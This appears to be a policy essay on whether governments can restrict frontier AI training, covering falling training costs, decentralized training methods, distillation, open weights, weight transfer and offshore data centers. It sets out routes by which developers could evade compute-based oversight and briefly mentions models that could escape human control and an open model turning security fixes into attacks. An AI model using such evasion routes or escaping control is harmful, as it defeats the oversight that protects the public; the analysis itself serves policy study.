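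States might add strict rules. Amodei wants federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states may exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that a proposed second version of New York's law could limit the computing resources that AI companies use. A developer could avoid a limit on computing in New York without leaving the country, since Texas and Tennessee already host some of the largest data centers. But if the limit applied to every company that sells in New York, a developer could not escape it by moving its chips to Abu Dhabi.

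No government that hosts leading developers is known to have blocked a frontier training run on safety grounds. Developers have therefore had no such ban to flee, so the lack of departures so far doesn't show whether they would stay or move abroad if a government imposed one.

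## Could frontier training become small enough to move like a clinic?

Frontier training runs have tended to grow, though OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But a government that bans a kind of model probably cares more about what the model can do than about how large its training run was, and the cost of reaching any given ability falls every year. Training a model with abilities that only a few companies can afford to reach today could eventually cost no more than a clinical trial in Próspera.

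### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The cost of training the newest models grows about 3.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's trend, but matching an existing model gets cheaper because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed. Researchers disagree widely about the size of that reduction.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three well-known estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Epoch AI found that it halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the reduction was fourfold a year, and a study of open models found about threefold.

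Some newer estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, it counts only the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and collects published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

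A controlled experiment gave a much lower figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes small models trained on different combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. Multiplied together, these come to about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of training. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks, so 1.9 is probably too low for the whole process.

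### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's newest models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

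A developer can lower a new model's loss with more compute, which makes frontier runs more expensive, or with better methods, which also make older abilities cheaper to reproduce. Loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series, which could distort the comparison. Two broader indexes of ability show no such acceleration, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences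 in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The new figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but weak evidence that the cost of a fixed ability now falls seven times faster.

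### What a $1 billion run would cost later

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a run, and the compute needed to match the result falls threefold a year. Six years later, an imitator would pay:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 3^6 = $1,000,000,000 ÷ 729 ≈ $1.4 million

That is close to the $1.1 million that Minicircle's 44 trial participants would have brought in at full price. Other estimates give very different answers:

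| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Cost after 3 years | Cost after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | $150 million | $23 million |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | $37 million | $1.4 million |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | $125,000 | $16 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | $4,600 | 2 cents |

These costs assume that the price of compute stays the same, so cheaper chips would lower them further. But the faster rates can't last six years, because they would cut the cost of matching a billion-dollar model to two cents, or to $1,000, which is probably also too low. The cost of the newest run can't keep rising at its current rate forever either. At 3.5-fold a year, it would go from $1 billion to $1.8 trillion in the same six years.

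The fall may slow partly because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that such improvements can even make very small runs worse. An imitator with a clinic's budget would therefore miss some of the savings measured at larger scales.

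Much of the better data also comes from stronger models, which write or filter the text that weaker models learn from. Imitators spend little partly because another company has already paid for the stronger model.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Developers can tune a cheap model to match another model on popular tests without making it as useful. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* observed that training compute has become a poorer measure of cost because reasoning models use more compute when they answer. None of the costs in the table includes the failed experiments that usually come before a successful run.

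### Training over many sites

A developer might also divide a large run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. But chips in an ordinary run update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

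DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, cuts communication between sites by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps, then sends the others the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again. Developers can reduce communication further by rounding the changes and sending only the largest ones. Each site records what it left out and adds it to later messages.

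Splitting a training run across sites wastes some compute, because each site works part of the time on an out-of-date copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduced effective compute by the same factor, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a run at one site.

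*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the public internet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips (about 20 H100-equivalents) could join. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers in each update, rounded to two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Because strangers might send useless or copied work, a program tested whether contributions improved the model and chose which ones to include.

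The resulting model had 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3% to Covenant's 80.6%. The volunteers had roughly matched a model that Meta released in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

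Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about a twentieth of the level at which the EU's heavier duties begin and roughly a thousandth of the Grok 4 run. Current frontier runs may be ten times larger than Grok 4's.

Training runs over the internet are growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar in size to those of the GPT-4 generation. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a frontier-scale site, but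 its members earn money by taking part.

Repeating the Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 5,000 participants with eight B200 GPUs each if dividing the work lost no efficiency, and several times more in practice. Each participant would have about $600,000 of equipment, little enough to pass for an ordinary small business. But the project would be hard to keep secret with so many owners, especially if the network had to advertise to recruit strangers.

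Large companies can link their own data centers more easily, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate problem for governments. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers developed a version of DiLoCo for linking data centers this way. According to a summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in a single data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although developers will probably enlarge single sites first.

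Those dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, four times the first phase in Abu Dhabi, so they would still be visible to satellites. Linking sites mainly helps a company that wants to put part of a training run in a permissive country. Under the American rule on renting chips, data centers that an operator links into a single unit already count as one.

### Learning from finished models

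Starting from a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper. One way to do this is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or 650 hours on a single H100 at a third of its rated speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $1,300, which is less than an average session at a San Diego stem-cell clinic.

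The smaller model comes close to its teacher, R1, on some tests. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, but the gap was wider on difficult science questions, where it scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold but probably not tenfold, partly because the developer must still do a lot of reinforcement learning.

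The White House similarly said in a memorandum of April 23, 2026, that unauthorized distillation does not reproduce a model's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, answered that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is of little use to a developer that wants to be first. The owner of the stronger model can also keep it private or sell it only to selected customers.

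When a developer publishes a model's weights, others don't need its permission to build on them. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes K3 as by far the largest open-weight model. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that a Western lab used a Kimi model in developing its own model, Inkling.

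Further training is also easier to spread over the internet than pretraining. In a run called INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used the attempts to improve an open model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections mattered less.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading developer finds a new method and narrowing as others copy it. A small group that wants a model with a forbidden ability may therefore do better to wait for an open model and train it further than to attempt a frontier training run. A rule on large training runs would not stop the group from doing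 this, though a rule on publishing weights might.

### How fast weights travel

Finished weights can already move more easily than a patient. The 2-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model is 16 trillion bits, and a 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Sending Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 75 minutes. Even a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second could send a trillion-weight model in about three days.

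The recipient needs far less hardware than the developer did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the 2-terabyte model, with a few more for working space. At $30,000 each including the building, 25 would cost $750,000. Serving millions of customers takes many more chips, but a small group that wants one copy for its own use does not need them. Smaller models can run on even cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

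### Data centers at sea and in orbit

If no country would host a run, a developer might try the ocean or space, but the data centers there so far are tiny. Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, in 2018 and raised it two years later. It used about 240 kilowatts, less than an eight-hundredth of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft has since said it is not building more. A Chinese project off Shanghai, which finished its first stage in October 2025, has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts.

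The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 into orbit in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. That was only an application, and a frontier run in orbit would need huge solar panels and radiators as well as the chips.

A ship is the more realistic option. Floating power plants of several hundred megawatts already supply countries that are short of electricity, so a developer could in principle moor one beside a barge full of chips. This would probably cost more than renting space on land, and the chips would often still need an export license.

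Law applies both at sea and in space. At sea, a permissive flag state could serve as the host. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers and must authorize and supervise what its companies do in space.

### What a delay is worth

If training a model to a given ability keeps getting cheaper, limits on large sites can only delay that ability. Suppose a government can detect a $1 billion training run but not a $10 million one. A hidden run could reach a forbidden ability that costs $1 billion today after about 6.6 years if costs fall twofold a year, 4.2 years at threefold, 2 years at tenfold and 1.5 years at 20-fold.

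The government could lower its size limit every year, but it would soon be regulating ordinary businesses. If the limit had to fall threefold a year, it would drop from 38,000 H100s to 760 within four years, or within two years if it had to fall tenfold a year. Epoch AI similarly argues that a rule that relies on large data centers won't reach models that can be trained over the internet on small, scattered machines.

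Developers could shorten the delay further with research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, developers under such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the wait finding better ways to train. They could do the same under a limit on the size of sites.

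The main argument for accepting a mere delay is that the strongest models appear first where a government could oversee them. Epoch AI reports that since 2023, every model at the frontier of its capability index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. This pattern has fairly solid causes. Some new methods help large runs most, companies with the most compute can use efficient methods too, and distillation requires a stronger model to copy. A dangerous ability would therefore probably appear first in a large company's model, where testers could find it before small groups could reproduce it.

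Even a lead of a few months can be useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by six to seven months. A software company with early access to the best closed models would have had about half a year to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could download a comparable model.

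Other dangers may not be fixable in half a year. Delaying a model that could escape human control helps only if researchers learn to control such models in the meantime. Pachocki's proposal is meant to ensure this by having developers commit not to cross each limit until they meet a set milestone for understanding and monitoring their models.

A long halt in one country would also undermine the reason for accepting the delay. If the United States stopped its developers for a year while Chinese developers continued at their recent pace, a seven-month lead would disappear within the year, and the strongest models would then appear outside American oversight. Chinese progress might slow without new American models to learn from, but nobody has measured by how much. For a limit to last much longer than the lead, other countries that can host frontier runs would have to adopt it too.
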